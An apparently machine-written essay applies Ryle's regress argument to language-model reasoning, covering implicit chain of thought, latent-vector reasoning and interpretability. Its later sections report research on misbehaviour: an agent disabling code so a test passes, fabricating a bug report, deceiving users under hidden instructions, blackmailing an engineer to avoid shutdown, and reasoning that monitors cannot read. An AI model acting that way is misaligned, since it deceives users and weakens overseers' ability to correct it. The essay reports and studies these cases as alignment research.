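A cook has to pick a recipe that suits the ingredients and judge what "until firm" means for the custard in the pan, and can do either well or badly. If picking and applying an instruction intelligently required a further instruction, the cook would have to pick and apply that one too, and would never start cooking. Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Ryle was thinking of operations such as calculating, rehearsing a lesson and following a map. People make mistakes in all of these and improve with practice, so the operations already require the intelligence they were supposed to explain.

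The same argument applies to a model that works out a train's arrival time by writing "The first hour takes it to 10:40". If the model could write a sensible token only by following an earlier written step, it could never write the first sensible token. The prompt may contain instructions, but the model still has to apply them to this train. So at least some of its competence must lie in the forward pass.

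Ryle's regress doesn't show how much skill a model needs beyond the steps it writes out. A model that tracks a ball under five cups by writing out each swap only has to apply one swap to one position in each forward pass, and a small lookup table could do that. Someone could accept Ryle's argument and still think that nearly everything impressive about a model comes from stringing such steps together. The argument matters more when the hard part is acting on the text. The Gemma model that Schmied and colleagues tested often calculated which button to press and then pressed a different one. If it had also written an instruction to press the right button, it would still have had to act on that instruction.

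### The intellectualists' reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, think the regress doesn't arise. On their view, people can act on a fact they know without consulting it first. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because they know that this opens the door, but they don't have to recite the fact to themselves. Using the knowledge is not a separate act that they could perform well or badly, so it needs no further instruction. Stanley later wrote that such knowledge can inform behaviour "in a non-deliberative way".

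Tanney objects that the person still has to apply the right fact in the right way. If an automatic mechanism ensures this, the mechanism explains the success, and it is unclear what the supposed grasp of a fact adds. Tanney also quotes Ryle's remark that thinking is something people do, carefully or carelessly, not something that happens in them like digestion.

Stanley and Williamson's reply, applied to language models, supports the idea that a model can know facts and use them without writing them down. A model that completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" might be an example. But the reply can't support the view that competence depends on written steps, because it rests on the claim that knowledge doesn't have to be stated before it can guide anything.

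Tanney's objection is also weaker for models than for people, because researchers can examine a model's mechanisms. If they found a mechanism for ordering adjectives that met Davies's conditions, saying that the model tacitly uses a rule would explain why altering it affects many different phrases. An intellectualist could call this knowledge of a fact and a follower of Ryle could call it know-how, but both would expect the same experimental results and agree that the model does not need to state the rule.

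### One channel for saying and doing

A cyclist who explains balancing badly can still show the skill by riding. A text-only model produces only text, so its performances, such as writing a sonnet, take the same form as its explanations, such as saying what a sonnet is. Even a model working as an agent deletes a file or runs a program by writing a command.

The training text also mixes the two. It contains sonnets and handbooks on writing them, chess games and chess manuals, and letters of apology and advice on how to apologise. The model's initial training rewards it for predicting the next token in all of these. Learning to state a rule and learning to follow it are therefore tasks of the same form, although a model can still learn one without the other. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to supply a rhyme. Since the model produces text both when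 it states a rule and when it follows one, we can't identify skill with whatever it does without words.

A line of written reasoning is particularly hard to classify. When a model writes "10:40", it states an intermediate result and also makes it available to later forward passes, so the chain serves as external working state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way a model computes with its J-space. Written and silent reasoning would then be parts of one process, which could continue for any number of steps but would have to pass through a single token at regular intervals.

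The paper also offers two explanations for why these internal states are tied so closely to words. A model can act only by producing tokens, so an internal format close to its vocabulary needs little translation. Alternatively, the format may suit a system whose inputs and outputs are both text, unlike people, whose brains have to convert sights and sounds into movements. If the first explanation is right, models that can also generate images may develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. They might then be able to draw something they could not easily describe, which would restore some of the contrast between the cyclist's ability to ride and ability to explain how.

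### Removing the steps

Training can teach a model that solves a task by writing out steps to solve it without writing them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this by removing the written steps a few at a time.

Their simplest example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360. They had the model write numbers backwards, because this made them easier to predict. It first learned to write the steps "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer, "8 0 4". In the next stage the training examples left out the first token of the steps, so the model had to go straight from the problem to "4 + 0 6 3". Each later stage removed another token from the front, until only the answer was left. At every stage, training minimised

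−log P(remaining steps and answer, given the problem)

Problems with longer numbers had up to about 250 tokens of written steps, and the researchers removed several tokens at a time. On seven-digit multiplication, the model did worse when they removed 16 tokens in each pass through the training data than when they removed 8. It also did worse when they removed tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning.

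The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with only 117 million weights, after three kinds of training.

| Digits in each number | Writes its steps | Trained only on answers | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

When tested, the models in the last two columns both see a problem and write only the answer, but they were trained differently. GPT-2 Small evidently had enough layers to multiply nine-digit numbers, but training on answers alone did not produce weights that could do it. This is consistent with the theorems about fixed depth, because multiplication does not require more serial steps as the numbers get longer.

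Deng and colleagues point out that written steps show a model how to solve a problem during training and serve as a scratchpad during use. In this experiment, the model needed written steps to learn the skill but could then solve the problems without them.

The method worked less well on the school word problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% with written steps, 51% after the researchers removed the steps, and 38% when trained only on answers. For Phi-3, another model, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so it kept almost none of the benefit of the steps. The results might be weaker because word problems vary more than multiplications do, or because Deng and colleagues trained on only about 378,000 of them, compared with 808,000 for each size of multiplication.

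*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a forerunner of this method, in which one model learned to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. The paper compares the result to people who have internalised a concept so thoroughly that they go straight to the conclusion. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether GPT-2 Small still works through the partial products internally or uses some other method.

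Newer models seem to be moving in this direction without anyone deleting their reasoning steps one by one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Practice might also remove a behaviour from the J-space, the internal states that the Jacobian lens can read. Anthropic's researchers raise this possibility for harmful behaviour, which could become automatic if training reinforced it often enough, and would then be missing from the model's text too.

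### Replacing words with vectors

Developers can also keep the intermediate steps without having the model write them in words. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the list of numbers from the model's last layer back into the first layer in place of a written token. The model can still use each intermediate result in the next step, but doesn't have to reduce it to a word. Hao and colleagues reported that this helped with planning and that the model seemed to explore several possibilities at once.

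It is less clear that these vectors, or lists of numbers, act as steps. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion weights to reason either in words or with five Coconut vectors. They then gave each model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, along with reasoning it had produced for a different question. If a model relies on its reasoning, this should make its answers much worse.

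| Model | Accuracy with written steps: own, swapped | Accuracy with vectors: own, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% |

Swapping the written steps changed between 53% and 75% of the answers, while swapping the vectors changed only 8% to 23% and had almost no effect on accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers altered the models' internal states to make their replies more cheerful. Altering the written steps raised the share of Qwen's replies with the intended personality from 8% to 94%, compared with a rise from 7.5% to 9.5% when they altered the vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are mostly placeholders, and that models trained this way rely on shortcuts such as patterns in the correct answers.

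The choice of MMLU weakens the first experiment. Models can answer most MMLU questions without reasoning, so vectors that help on other tasks may have been unnecessary here. The swapped text was also more misleading than the swapped vectors, because a written chain from another question may explicitly support a different option. Such a chain can lead a model to the wrong answer even if it could have answered correctly without one. The experiment shows that written reasoning influences these models' answers and that the vectors have little effect, but it doesn't show whether this holds on problems that require several steps.

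### When the vectors hold intermediate results

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a related method in which a model learns to match the internal state it would have reached just before the answer if it had written out its steps. They used a tiny three-layer transformer that produced six vectors before each answer, and they chose a task where every intermediate result is known.

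The model received a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and had to calculate

s₁ = x₁, then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the numbers 4, 7 and 3, the intermediate result is 4 × 7 + 1 = 29. The final answer is 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which leaves 38.

On problems of this length, the researchers could read the intermediate result from all six vectors. To check whether the model used it, they changed the second number in the problem, which made the answer wrong, and then restored activations from the original run. Restoring them at the first vector recovered about 80% of the correct answers, but restoring them at the later vectors recovered none. The model therefore relied on the early vectors and did not need the copy of the result in the later ones. Information about the last number in the problem reached the answer without passing through the vectors.

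With three operations, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, the researchers could usually find only the last one or two. They attribute this to how much earlier information a problem lets the model discard. For example, if the next number is 10, both 29 and 34 lead to 41, because 291 and 341 leave the same remainder after division by 50. Which of the two came before then no longer affects the answer. Division by a prime number, such as 53, merges two possibilities this way only if the multiplier is a multiple of the prime. Otherwise, every earlier number continues to affect the answer. With prime divisors, the model's accuracy fell and the intermediate results largely disappeared from its vectors.

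The cups problem is like the prime case because swaps are reversible and no swap makes the earlier ones irrelevant. This suggests that vectors trained this way would be least reliable on the long serial problems for which models most need a loop. The network was very small, though, and had only six vectors for problems with up to 31 operations.

The training method may matter too. *SIM-CoT* (2025) notes that Coconut's training checks only the final answer, while CODI's imitates a whole line of reasoning. Its own method trains the vectors step by step, which made training more stable. A model is unlikely to learn to store one step in each vector if nothing in its training rewards that. Reasoning without words can't be assumed to be either skilled intuition or silent step-by-step work, because the same network did one kind of calculation on short problems and another on longer ones.

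### Changing what a model would say

Words can also influence silent processing. If a model reasons internally with states that it is disposed to put into words, changing what it would say in a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

Anthropic's researchers found some indirect evidence for this by comparing models before and after they were trained to act as an assistant. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the trained model was still reading that sentence, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" were prominent in its J-space. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the words included "safe". Before assistant training, the model showed only words like "pain" and "now" at that point for either dose. Training the model in what to say as an assistant had apparently also changed how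 it read the user's message.

The researchers tested the idea directly with counterfactual reflection training. They collected ten thousand unfinished tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5 and interrupted each at a random turn with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" In one task, Claude had just disabled part of a program to make a failing test go away. After each interruption, Claude wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone, without training it to do the task differently.

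During testing, nobody interrupted the model and it wrote no reflections. In one test, it had to summarise progress after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one to report. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, the model played professionals with hidden instructions to mislead, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

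After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the model's J-space during these tests. The researchers then removed the internal states for some such words.

| Test | Original model: before and after removal | Reflection-trained model: before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fabricated bug | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.07, 0.22 |
| Role-play with hidden instructions | 0.38, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.23 |

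Removing the listed concepts eliminated nearly all the improvement on the first test. On the second, it also made the original model worse, and the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement on the second test must therefore have come from something else, perhaps concepts not on the researchers' list.

The training resembles the gradual removal of written steps, since in both cases the model learns from text that it later doesn't write. But the multiplication steps led up to the answer, whereas the reflections came after the point where the model would normally act. The reflections could therefore show the model which considerations applied, but not what to do next.

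Both tests measure honesty in what the model writes, so the behaviour that changed was also verbal. One might expect that training a model to write honestly when asked would also make it write honestly unprompted. It would be more surprising if the training stopped the model from fabricating a bug in the first place, which neither test examined.

A model can also act against what it seems disposed to say. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for that option. The internal objection did affect the text when they made Claude state a factual error, which it nearly always corrected or stopped after stating.

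### Reasons compared with practice

Ryle's chess pupil learned every maxim and still played badly, which suggests that practice should help more than explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and can use this for blackmail.

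Researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4 practice, training it on about ten thousand examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples had the same good outcome but the AI also discussed its values and the reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The advantage remained when the two sets of examples were the same size. With about three times as much text that included this discussion, the rate was roughly 1%.

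In another set of training texts, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Claude did as well on the test after training on three million tokens of this advice as it did after training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

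For a system that works in text, an example of good advice is both an explanation and a performance, so we can't credit the improvement from training on advice to theory or practice alone. Giving good advice about a particular person's problem takes judgement, and an adviser who only recited principles would do it badly. The advice also had to be good as well as relevant, since training on it reduced misbehaviour only to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the stage in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution more closely.

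Training on advice may also have worked by teaching the model to write better deliberations, which then led to better actions. In the blackmail scenario, the original model sometimes wrote that its goals justified using the affair. After the training, it went through five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and decided to accept the shutdown. This explanation is less likely for reflection training, because the model wrote no reflections in those tests.

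Text that contains no examples of the required choice can help too. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanatory documents can also change what a model learns from examples. They gave two models documents describing different principles, then trained both on identical examples, and the models learned different values. Examples of good behaviour are consistent with many principles, and the documents seem to have influenced which principle each model learned from the examples.

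This kind of transfer is unreliable. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also noticed a gap between what their models said Claude believed and what they said they believed themselves. A model can evidently learn a description of good character and still fail to act on it in an unfamiliar setting.

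### A difference of degree

In Deng and colleagues' experiment on eleven-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small combined silent and written competence, doing part of the calculation silently and part in writing. It could not learn to do the whole calculation silently, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers removed all the written steps. When they removed only some, it still got more than 70% of the answers right and worked four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. The share it could do silently changed with more training and with the length of the numbers.

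The result also depends on what a tester changes or asks for. Swapping Coconut's vectors made little difference on exam questions, while changing the vectors in Liang and Pan's network could determine the answer to a calculation. Claude broke lines correctly with no number in its J-space, but numbers appeared there when someone asked how long the lines were. Its knowledge of the line length was therefore reportable before the question only if "reportable" means that the model could represent it in words when asked, rather than that it was already doing so.

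The distinction is still not arbitrary, because for a given model, task and test, it is a matter of fact whether removing the written steps lowers accuracy. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory are true, no amount of training should let a standard transformer solve sufficiently long serial problems in one pass.
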